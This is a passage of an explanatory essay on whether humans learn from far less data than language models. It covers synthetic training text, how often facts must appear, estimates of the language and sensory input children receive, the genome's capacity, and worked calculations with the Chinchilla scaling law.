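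Microsoft applied the idea to general knowledge with its phi models. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, largely on artificial text in the style of textbooks. It processed 150 billion tokens in training, counting repeats. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 had five times as many parameters and processed 2 trillion tokens. On WinoGrande, a larger collection of Winograd-style puzzles, phi-1.5 scored about 73 percent and the Llama model about 69. On HellaSwag, the test of sensible endings, phi-1.5 scored about 48 percent and the Llama model about 57.

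Other tests gave uneven results. On EWoK's questions about how objects move, Ivanova and colleagues found that phi-1.5 beat every other model and people too. But when they swapped the names and objects in the questions, which should make no difference, the overall scores of phi-1.5 and its successor phi-2 varied by as much as 7 points. Phi-2 matched the largest models in some areas but did worse on spatial relations than a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that the synthetic training text is responsible.

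How much these models count as evidence depends on whether the total includes the text used to train the large models that wrote their stories and textbooks. Those large models were first trained on the usual enormous collection of text, and they passed on a selection from it. The same is true of BabyLM's interaction track, where a small model may learn from a large one. In the 2025 winner, a Llama model, itself trained on a large amount of text, graded the stories that a small model wrote. According to Charpentier and colleagues, fewer than a million words' worth of tokens in such exchanges brought gains comparable to those of a model trained on 100 million, particularly in keeping a story coherent and tracking the things in it.

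Synthetic text also seems able to replace natural text only up to a point. Several BabyLM entries did best with a mixture of the two, and in one, performance fell once synthetic text dominated the mixture.

These models are weak evidence about total sample efficiency, because a full count of the data has to include what the teacher was trained on. They do show that ordinary web text is an inefficient way to convey common sense, and that a much smaller amount of well-chosen text can convey a good deal of it. This matters in practice because a company that already owns a large model has already paid to train the teacher.

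### How many times a fact must appear

A model trained on 100 million words may lack a fact because the text never included it, or because the text included it too few times for the model to learn it. Only the second is a failure of sample efficiency, since a person who read the same text couldn't learn the missing facts from it either.

Daniel Kokotajlo roughly estimated how often the names GPT-3 could identify had appeared in its training, by looking up how many web pages mentioned each one. Several names got about ten thousand hits. Since GPT-3's training data covered only part of the web, he guessed that each name had appeared in training between a hundred and a thousand times. GPT-3 described Kokotajlo himself as a filmmaker, which is true of a better-known man with the same name. Someone else then tried an Estonian politician with 33,000 hits, and GPT-3 identified him as an Estonian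 software developer. Search hits are evidently a poor guide to what was in the training data, which probably favoured the interests of people who write a lot online.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each question in a trivia test. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25 percent of questions right when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were around ten thousand. To check that the documents caused the difference, they retrained a smaller model without some of them, and it did worse on the matching questions. A document can mention two things without stating how they are related, so fewer documents actually stated each fact than these counts suggest. Still, tens of documents mentioning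 both were often too few for the model to answer correctly.

The amount of text a model needs to learn a fact depends on how often the text states the fact and how many statements the model needs. Suppose a text states a fact once in every ten million words, and a model needs a hundred statements to learn it. The model then has to read a billion words. A person who reads 100 million words of the same text meets the fact ten times, which would be plenty for many facts. If the person needs all ten statements, the model needs ten times as much text as the person. If the person needs only one or two, the model needs 50 to 100 times as much.

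In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues inserted passages about invented people and things into the training data of partly trained models, then tracked the probability the models gave to the facts in those passages. The probability jumped after each encounter with a fact and then decayed as the models trained on other text. A fact became established only if the models encountered it again before the gain from the last encounter had faded. This would explain why rare facts are so hard to learn, since the gains from encounters too far apart never add up, however long training lasts. Repeating a passage word for word produced larger jumps than rewording it, but the models also forgot the repeated passage faster.

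Later experiments found a sharp threshold as well. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, the model memorised almost none of them, even after long training. Above that share, it memorised them rapidly. The threshold was lower for larger models. Training appears to use a model's limited capacity for whatever lowers the loss most, and memorising a rare fact usually lowers it less than other uses of that capacity.

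In Part 3.3 of their series *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes/no question. These figures are for models filled to capacity, so a model with room to spare may learn a particular fact from fewer exposures.

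### Reciting a string and using a fact

Models can sometimes reproduce text that appeared only a few times in their training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, got GPT-2 to reproduce passages that each occurred in just one training document. But the passages were often repeated within that document (one 87-character string appeared ten times), so the result does not show that one exposure is enough.

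Knowing a fact also involves much more than reciting a string. One participant in the discussion of GPT-3's memory proposed a test with an invented animal. If the training data includes the statement that Ixlthubs live in the water, does the model assign a higher probability to their living in the Pacific, or to their being unable to survive on land? A person who had read the statement once would consider both more likely.

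Allen-Zhu and Li ran a large experiment of this kind in Part 3.1 of the same series (2023). They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birthplace, university and employer. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had one biography, the models could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only about a tenth of the test questions correctly. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, the models answered more than nine tenths correctly.

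The probes showed why. Models trained on a single biography per person tied each detail to the words that happened to come before it, while models trained on several tied it to the person's name, which is where a question starts. The variety of a fact's wordings therefore mattered more than the number of repetitions for whether a model could use the fact, and counts of exposures that ignore variety can mislead in either direction.

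Even with varied wording, a model may learn a fact mainly in one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. Given the celebrity, it named the parent correctly 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. Text about famous people usually goes from the celebrity to the parent, and the model had learned the connection mainly in that order. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the percentages will have changed. The more lasting point is that this weakness affects what training stores in the parameters. A model can easily reverse the same statement when it appears in the input.

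## How much data a person learns from

Language models needed billions of words to pick up facts and common sense. Whether that is a lot depends on how much language people encounter while growing up. Nobody has counted every word a child encounters throughout childhood, so researchers record children for a day at a time, count the words and extrapolate.

### Counting the words a child hears

Many of these recordings use LENA, a system that captures the sounds around a child and estimates how many words adults speak. Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues (2017) collected 3,213 twelve-hour recordings of children between 2 and 48 months old for *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis*. Children in poorer families heard fewer adult words a day, but the number also varied widely among families of similar means.

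*Growing Up in a Digital World*, a study of 84 two-year-olds, found that they heard an average of 17,267 words a day from adults, with a range of 4,228 to 34,418. At the average rate, a child hears 6.3 million words a year, close to Hart and Risley's older estimate of 6 million, and would hear about 76 million by age 12. The lowest daily total would give 19 million words by that age, and the highest 151 million. The BabyLM organisers round the figure up to 100 million by age 12 or 13, which seems reasonable because older children also read and listen to their classmates.

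Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour throughout childhood. Someone awake 15 hours a day for 18 years is awake for about 99,000 hours, which makes just under 200 million words. The hourly rate is plausible. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* reviews home recordings of young children and finds averages between 972 and 2,729 adult words an hour. Over the same 99,000 hours, those rates would make 96 million to 270 million words.

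In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) roughly bounds the number of words a person takes in by age 20. At the upper end, a child hears a million words a month, or more than 200 million by 20, and reading two or three books a week from childhood on could bring the total to 400 million. At the lower end, a child hears 100,000 words a month and reads little, for a total of about 30 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) estimates 350 million words by college age, which is near the top of this range.

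The lower bound is a better guide than the average to how much language a person needs. Frank points out that a child who hears very little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. Even under very generous assumptions, a small child hears far fewer words than a model is trained on. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives an example in which adults talk to a child at 100 words a minute for 12 hours every day, and the child still hears only 105 million words by the age of four.

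### How much more text models read

Counted in words, GPT-3 trained on about 1,100 times as much language as the adult in Patel's calculation encounters, about 560 times as much as Frank's keen reader, and about 7,500 times as much as someone at the bottom of Frank's range. Dividing GPT-3's 300 billion tokens by the 200 million words in Patel's calculation gives 1,500, but that compares tokens with words.

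Newer models train on far more text. The counts in the table come from the developers' own reports: *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026), *Kimi K2* (2025), Microsoft (2026) on MAI-Thinking-1, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The last column assumes three quarters of a word per token, which is rough for text that includes code and many languages.

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Multiple of an adult's 200 million words |
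|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.3 trillion | 1,100 |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2 trillion | 31,000 |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 47,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 58,000 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | 30 trillion | 110,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 120,000 |

The amount of text in a token varies somewhat between models. A single token in *Motif 3* can span several words, so its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion if counted the way comparable models count them.

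Patel estimates that the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference from people "close to a million fold". Counting each word as one token, as Patel does, a millionfold difference takes 200 trillion tokens. At 0.75 words per token, it takes about 267 trillion. The 2026 models in the table trained on 30,000 to 120,000 times as many words as an adult has encountered, so Patel's figure holds only at the very top of Patel's token range, or for a person who has encountered very little language. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 800,000 times as many words as someone at Frank's lower bound has encountered.

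The leading closed models may have trained on more than any of these. In December 2026 Our World in Data charted the training computation of notable AI models and found no figure for about half of them, including many of the newest leading ones. The highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At six operations per parameter per token, that would be enough to train a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token on about 150 trillion tokens. Training on hundreds of trillions of tokens is therefore roughly feasible, but OpenAI may have used the computation quite differently.

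None of these ratios measures sample efficiency. The ratio grew about a hundredfold between GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro because developers chose to train on more text, and the newer models can do far more with what they learned and know more facts than any adult. Frank adds that researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help but give models hard reasoning problems. He still expects a difference to remain under fairer testing, because adults pass most of the tests set for models after encountering far less language.

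### What the senses add

So far the comparison has counted only language. The writer who disagreed with Byrnes about driving argued in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that this is unfair to models. Children hear words while they are looking, touching and moving, and they have often learned what a thing is before they learn its name. A child who already knows about animals and stripes can attach the word "zebra" to the right animal at once. A model trained only on text has to learn the word's meaning from the words around it.

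The amount of data the senses supply depends greatly on how one counts it. The post's appendix starts from an estimate by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and by the 16,000 hours a child is awake in its first four years. The result is 1.15 petabytes, 57 times the 20 terabytes he assumed for 10 trillion tokens of text.

The post's author revised this in three ways. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits a second, where LeCun had assumed 80. The two eyes see almost the same scene, so the second adds perhaps a fifth. The largest published training sets have also grown, to about 40 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Over the first 12 years of life, the revised estimate is

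10 bits/s × 1 million fibres × 1.2 × 200 million waking seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

or about 300 terabytes. Storing 40 trillion tokens takes 80 terabytes at 2 bytes each, but much of that is predictable, and the post's author estimates that a token carries only about 4 bits of real information.

| Estimate | Person's input | Training text | Input relative to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, vision to age 4 | 1.15 petabytes | 20 terabytes | 57 times as much |
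| Revised, vision to age 12, by storage | 300 terabytes | 80 terabytes | 4 times as much |
| Revised, vision to age 12, by information | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 1.6 × 10^14 bits | 15 times as much |
| All senses to adulthood, a billion bits a second | 4 × 10^17 bits | 1.6 × 10^14 bits | 2,500 times as much |
| Patel, all senses to adulthood | Tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | 40 trillion tokens | Roughly 1/4,000 to 1/100 |

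A commenter on the post took the rate of a billion bits a second from a 2024 paper. That rate measures how much data the sense organs gather. The optic nerve carries about a hundredth of that, because the retina compresses what it receives.

Patel counts in a different unit. His estimate of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, spread over 99,000 waking hours, comes to roughly 30 to 1,000 tokens a second. The retina sends about 12 million bits a second, so each of his tokens would have to stand for at least 12,000 bits, compared with about 4 for a token of text.

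Counting bits exaggerates how much a child can learn from, since most of what the eye sends at one moment repeats what it sent the moment before. Patel's unit may be closer to what a learner can use, but nobody knows how much text a second of sight is equivalent to. If Patel's estimate is right, GPT-3 trained on about 1 to 30 times as much data as an adult, which would explain most of the difference for that model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would still have trained on roughly 80 to 3,300 times as much as an adult. Byrnes points out that models' totals should also include images and video. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 on a further 15 trillion tokens of data that included more than text.

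Blind and deaf people are the best evidence that the senses matter less than this. Byrnes and Patel both argue that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, except at things that need sight, and Byrnes says the same of deafblind people. Neither cites a study, but the general point is hard to dispute. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, and later earned a university degree and wrote several books.

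How much this proves depends on how much sensory data blindness removes. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision makes up more than 99 percent of the data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5 percent. If that is right, then on the revised estimate of vision, a blind child would receive by age 12 only about a seventh of the information in 40 trillion tokens, and a deafblind child even less. The post's author instead guesses that the other senses together carry about as much data as vision. In that case, a blind child loses only about half the data and still receives far more than a model does.

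Patel also argues that deaf people who only sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. This argument is less convincing, because a child in a signing family may take in plenty of language through signing.

People don't need sight to become generally intelligent, so a count in which sight supplies nearly all the data is a poor measure of how much they need. But blind people still have touch and movement, which a text-only model lacks. The evidence from blindness can't rule out that a modest amount of physical experience contributes a great deal to general intelligence, particularly to the everyday knowledge that people seldom write down.

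### Models trained on recordings from infants' cameras

Researchers can test some of this by training models on what a child sees and hears. The article *A Camera Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* describes a model that learned from 61 hours of video recorded by a camera on the head of a child named Sam. The researchers gave it still frames paired with transcripts of the speech Sam heard at the time. Much of that speech had nothing to do with what was in view, but the model learned to match many words with the right pictures. It was nearly as accurate as two models trained on far more language.

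Sixty-one hours is about five days of a toddler's waking life, so pictures can evidently help a model learn a lot from a small amount of language. However, matching a word to a picture is a narrow skill, and the result doesn't show whether the same is true of grammar or reasoning.

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used a larger collection called BabyView, with about 1,500 hours of video, but trained their models only on the transcripts, which held 2.8 million tokens from 20 English-speaking families. On a grammar test where guessing scores 50 percent, a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 scored 58 percent after training on the family with the most speech and 67 percent after training on all 20. On EWoK, the test of world knowledge, it scored 50 percent both times, no better than guessing.

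This fits the earlier finding that grammar comes first, but it is weak evidence about what a child could learn. The transcripts together contain about as many words as the average two-year-old in *Growing Up in a Digital World* hears in four months. The models also received none of the video, from which a child would learn, for example, that a cup is on a table.

The experiment was a better test of whether children get a better kind of language than models do. Frank had suggested that they might, because adults simplify what they say to children and children take part in the conversation. Feng and colleagues found that models trained on some families' speech did better than models trained on others', and that the amount of speech did not fully explain the difference. Both the choice of words and the way speakers responded to each other seemed to matter.

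But speech to children does not seem to be especially good training text in general. Earlier work that Feng and colleagues discuss found that a model may learn less from it than from BabyLM's usual mixture of speech and writing. If conversation helps children learn, that is probably because they can ask questions, answer them and be corrected, none of which is possible for a model trained on transcripts.

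### What evolution could have supplied

Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn's brain is not a blank network. One might regard evolution as a person's pretraining and childhood as brief fine-tuning. On this view, it is unfair to compare a child with a model that starts from random weights.

The usual reply is that the genome is too small to hold what a model stores in pretraining. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries 2 bits, which makes the whole genome about 750 megabytes. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives a similar figure and notes that a small language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 12 gigabytes. Patel makes the same argument but puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, which counts a full byte for each letter.

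The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Storing one bit about each would take 25,000 times the genome's capacity, and the genome also has to describe the rest of the body. The genome cannot contain knowledge of a particular language either, since a child can grow up speaking any language.

Even if the whole genome were stored knowledge about language and the world, it would be worth only 1.5 billion tokens, at 4 bits a token. GPT-3 would still have learned from about 170 times as much data as an adult, counting both the genome and the 267 million tokens the adult has encountered.

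This calculation shows that people do not inherit a large store of facts. Evolution's contribution could still be large, because a short genetic instruction can replace far more data than it contains. A rule for how nerve cells should connect can lay down billions of connections in a regular pattern, much as a few lines of code define a network with billions of parameters. The genome has room for the brain's architecture, for the rules by which connections change, and for whatever directs the brain toward what is worth learning. Frank adds that infants may start with some "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events.

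On Patel's podcast, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued that evolution's more significant product was the brain's loss functions, the measures of error or success that it learns to improve. A language model has only one during pretraining, but people have many, including hunger, pain, the reactions of other people, curiosity and surprise. On this account, the genome only has to make a child care about the right things, and the child can then learn from experience what faces or tools are like.

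Video games provide some evidence for this. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must get a long series of moves right before scoring any points, so a program that tries moves at random learns almost nothing. The 2026 post that Byrnes disputes cites Agent57, a program that was also rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. It beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari test, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. The right reward can therefore make an otherwise hopeless problem learnable, although a high final score does not show that the program learned quickly.

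The post's author thinks that reward functions explain part of the difference but expects them to be expensive to reproduce. Curiosity may be simple enough to write down, but evolution took a very long time to tune the more specialised drives, and developers would have to design those by hand or pay for a search. According to the author, Byrnes does not think that rewards explain much of the difference, and attributes it instead to a learning method that nobody has yet discovered.

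Nobody can quantify how much of the difference in data needs between people and models evolution explains. If the brain's inherited design is good enough, evolution might explain nearly all of the part that sensory data doesn't. Models would still need just as much text, so critics would still be right that machines learn inefficiently, and evolution would help explain why. Evolution also cannot account for everything people learn quickly, as Ilya Sutskever's examples of mathematics and programming show.

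### What people bring from earlier experience

Adults also learn new things quickly because they have already learned so much else. The post that Byrnes disputes describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues in which people played a simple platform game they had never seen. They could guess at once that they controlled the human-looking figure, ladders were for climbing, spikes were dangerous and a key would open a door.

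The researchers then made versions of the game that removed such clues. One replaced the recognisable objects with plain blocks. Others added distracting blocks, used background patterns to hide which surfaces a player could stand on, or made things that worked the same way look different. Another turned the whole game on its side, so that gravity pulled in an unfamiliar direction.

Most of these changes slowed people down considerably even when made one at a time. When the researchers hid the main clues about objects all at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. They explored almost at random, and many said they had fallen back on memorising moves. A program that learned through curiosity, tested on a smaller version of the game, was hardly affected by the loss of most of these clues, because it had never used them. It did slow down when things that worked alike no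 longer looked alike.

Familiar clues therefore made at least a tenfold difference on this game. The full effect of earlier experience must be larger, because even in the hardest version people still knew how to move around a space, that objects stay where they are, and that actions have effects.

But some differences between people and programs are much larger than a factor of ten. By the post's estimate, DeepMind's program AlphaStar studied about 18 years of human play and then played itself for some 13,300 years to reach the top level of the strategy game StarCraft II. A person can become competitive in under a year.

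Stronger evidence comes from the opposite approach, giving a program the knowledge that people bring. A commenter on the post cites a 2021 paper whose program started with a built-in notion of objects, physics, agents and goals, and learned simple Atari-style games almost as quickly as people do. This suggests that in simple games, much of people's advantage comes from what they already know. However, the program was not a neural network trained in the usual way, so the result does not show that today's methods could use such knowledge equally well.

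However, earlier experience cannot explain the difference in how much text people and models learn from, because the 200 million words already include all the language an adult has met since birth. What someone learned before a driving lesson or a new game affects only their marginal sample efficiency, and the fair comparison there is with a model that has finished pretraining.

One also cannot explain the difference away by multiplying together the effects of the senses, evolution and earlier experience, because they overlap. Much of a person's earlier experience came through the senses, and evolution shaped how much the brain could learn from it. The LessWrong post concludes that most of the difference disappears on closer examination, while Patel thinks people are still thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient. The post is more convincing on games and driving. In language,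 however, a blind person who has encountered 30 million words can learn to reason about unfamiliar problems, and no known method produces a model that can do so from that much text. Some of the remaining difference may come from the size of the brain, which has nearly a thousand times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters.

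## Whether larger models need less data

Some researchers think people can learn from less text than GPT-3 because the brain is a much larger network, and larger networks usually learn more from each token. If enough parameters can make up for a lack of text, people's learning method may be no better than GPT-3's.

The human brain has an estimated 100 trillion to 150 trillion synapses. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain has about 570 to 860 times as many parameters as GPT-3. Newer models are closer to the brain in size. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, a twentieth of the lower estimate for the brain. The LessWrong post that Byrnes disputes uses a rumoured 10 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a fifteenth of the higher estimate.

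Counting a synapse as one parameter is a convention, and the true figure could be higher or lower. In 2021 Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, so a synapse may be worth many parameters. Byrnes argues that much of the activity in a living cell does no useful computing. Similarly, engineers may need 22 parameters to describe the physics of a transistor, although in a computer it only switches on and off.

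Much of the brain also does things other than process language. Its two main language areas have perhaps 400 to 700 million neurons. At a thousand synapses per neuron, that is 400 to 700 billion synapses, only two to four times GPT-3's parameter count. But understanding what a sentence is about presumably uses much more of the brain than those two areas.

### Where the hypothesis comes from

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The larger models needed fewer tokens and fewer parameter updates to reach a given loss. The results followed a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters and the amount of data. With plenty of text, doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5 percent.

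Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with a fixed computing budget should train a very large model on relatively little text, and end training well before the model stops improving. GPT-3 appeared four months later, and its unusually large size and small dataset fit that advice.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen took GPT-3 as evidence for the broader claim that simple networks become intelligent when they are large enough and learn from varied enough data. On this view, the human brain is essentially a scaled-up primate brain. Branwen argued that a network trained on many tasks learns what to expect from tasks in general, and so becomes "dramatically more sample-efficient" at new ones.

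Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) overturned Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to spend a training budget. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had reduced them on the same timetable regardless of the run's length, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. When the timetable matched each run's length, the best use of a larger budget was to increase parameters and text in equal proportion.

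To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher.

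Chinchilla's success showed that Gopher was too large for its compute budget. It did not show that large models learn less per token, because Chinchilla used nearly five times as much text. A developer short of text instead of compute would have had reason to choose a larger model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists the sample efficiency of larger models as a separate finding.

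### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised more than 400 training runs in a formula now known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on limited text.

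The exponents α and β set how quickly the two extra losses shrink. With the original values, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21 percent, and doubling the text cuts the third by 18 percent. Halving the third term takes about 12 times as much text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that these constants fitted the data poorly. They recovered 240 of the runs from the colours and positions of points on a published chart and refitted the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded their constants too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The new constants imply that a compute-optimal model, one that reaches the lowest loss its computing budget allows, needs about 20 tokens per parameter. This matches the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

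| Fit | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2,085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 |

### What an infinitely large model would save

The formula adds the two extra losses separately, so more parameters can remove the second term but don't change the third. This limits how much training text a larger model can save.

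First, take a compute-optimal model. Training compute is 6 × N × D, so with a fixed budget, 1 percent more parameters means 1 percent less text. The extra parameters lower the second term by α percent of its value, and the lost text raises the third by β percent of its value. At the best split these two changes cancel out:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

Second, it follows that the size term is β/α times the data term. The two together come to

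(1 + β/α) × B / D^β

Third, compare this with an infinitely large model trained on a smaller amount of text, D′. Its size term is zero, so its whole extra loss is B / D′^β. Setting the two extra losses equal gives

D / D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

An infinitely large model would need about an eighth of the text that a compute-optimal model needs for the same loss. With the original constants, the compute-optimal model needs 1.82 raised to the power 3.57, or about 8.5, times as much text. With the 2024 constants, it needs about 7.1 times as much. Patel's essay gives a rounder figure of about 10.

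A brain-sized model gets only part of this reduction in data. By the Chinchilla law, if Claude Mythos were compute-optimal, a model 15 times as large would reach the same loss with about a quarter of the text. The brain's extra size therefore explains only about a fourfold difference in data, though the LessWrong post cites the same law in support of the size explanation.

GPT-3 would gain even less, because it was already very large for the amount of text it had, with only 1.7 tokens per parameter. The original constants give it a loss of

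1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00

GPT-3's limited size accounts for only 0.06 of its loss. An infinitely large model would match that loss with about 140 billion tokens, where its data term would be 0.31. That is a little under half of the data GPT-3 used. A brain-sized network, with 100 trillion parameters, would need about 150 billion tokens, so by this formula it is already close to the minimum.

A person encounters roughly 300 million tokens of language by adulthood. An infinitely large model trained on that many tokens would reach a loss of about 3.4, which is equivalent to choosing each token from 31 equally likely options, compared with about 7 options for GPT-3. A compute-optimal model with about 100 million parameters, trained on 2.6 billion tokens, would match that loss, and it would be smaller than the smallest of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper.

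The table repeats the calculation with the 2024 constants and with Kaplan and colleagues' earlier formula, which combines the two terms differently:

L = [(6.4 × 10^13 / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10^13 / D]^0.103

They measured loss on different text, so the losses in the last row are comparable only with each other.

| Fit | Loss for GPT-3 | Tokens for an infinite model to match it | Loss for an infinite model with 300 million tokens |
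|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 2.00 | 140 billion | 3.43 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.01 | 110 billion | 3.47 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 1.66 | 130 billion | 3.11 |

The saving in data is larger for small models trained on a lot of text, which many developers now prefer because they are cheaper to run. An infinitely large model could match the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, with about 18 times less data using the original constants and 37 times less using the newer ones. That is still at least 50 billion tokens, well over a hundred times what a person encounters.

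### How far to trust the calculation

Patel says that different constants would not change the nature of the result, which is true of the constants researchers have found but not of all possible ones. When the two exponents are equal, the saving is a factor of 2^(1/β), so exponents of 0.1 would give a factor of about a thousand. The two fits above put the exponents between 0.28 and 0.37, which makes a saving that large unlikely.

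The assumption that the two extra losses simply add up is more doubtful. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested it on two large sets of training runs. The Chinchilla law did well for ordinary models but was off by several percent where size and text were most out of balance. Increasing both together lowered the loss more than the law allows. They got better predictions by raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power:

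L = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

Two models have the same loss under this formula whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal, so k drops out and the saving is again (1 + β/α)^(1/β), but with different fitted exponents. With the exponents that Videau and colleagues report, an infinitely large model reduces the data needed by a factor of about 8 on one set of runs and 3 on the other, compared with 14 and 8 under the Chinchilla law fitted to the same runs. Dropping the assumption therefore weakens the size explanation, because extra parameters help less when there is little text to learn from.

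Hoffmann and colleagues also assumed that a model sees each piece of text only once. A developer short of data would train on the same text many times, as Kaplan and colleagues did when they trained models on small datasets until the loss stopped improving. Their formula still implies that reaching GPT-3's loss takes 130 billion tokens, but they had not tuned their safeguards against overfitting for each size of model and dataset. *Pre-training under infinite compute* did tune them, using a penalty on large parameter values that was 30 times stronger than usual, and the loss then kept falling towards a floor as models grew. The single-pass figures therefore probably understate what a very large model could learn from the amount of text a person encounters, but even with repetition, a fixed amount of text limits what a larger model can achieve.

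A bigger worry is extrapolating the Chinchilla law to the brain. The largest model used to fit the law had about 16 billion parameters, and the brain has at least 6,000 times as many synapses. The ratio of text to size is even further outside the data. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while a person gets about 3 tokens per million synapses.

The formula is inaccurate when a model has very much or very little text for its size. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that constants fitted to ordinary runs overestimate the benefit of more text when a model already has an extremely large amount. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the formula fitted them badly. Some of these runs had losses up to 70 percent higher than other models with similar compute. The high losses count against the idea that huge models do unexpectedly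 well on little text, but Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain them, and poor training settings may have caused them.

All these formulas also predict loss rather than ability. According to Branwen's later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, even GPT-2 seems better than people at guessing the next token, although people are far better at most tasks that matter. (In 2020 Branwen had put people ahead at guessing tokens too.) If the later essay is right, no person reaches GPT-3's loss after 300 million tokens, so calculating how much text it takes to reach that loss does not directly measure what people achieve.

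The size explanation could still be right if a very large model were much more capable than a small one with the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues found no sign of a related effect. When they tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training data, how well a model predicted that text depended almost entirely on its loss on text like the training data, not on how long it had trained or how many layers it had. But they tested only prediction, in models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the finding might not hold for reasoning in a model a thousand times larger.

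### Whether people are on a different curve

Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". By his estimate, people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than today's models. Even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data as today's models, so making them larger cannot close the gap. The evidence supports him for transformers trained in the usual way. Larger size could not close even a gap of a few hundred times, and the main departures from the Chinchilla law that researchers have measured suggest that it saves less text than the law predicts.

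The calculation does not show why people are on a different curve, and size could be part of the reason. A very large network might learn differently if its developers trained it to do so. Branwen objects to Patel's argument on these grounds. The Chinchilla law describes how to save compute when training one design with roughly standard settings on average web text, and researchers have already found ways to get more from each token. Branwen thinks the law puts at most a loose bound on how much text a network trained another way would need.

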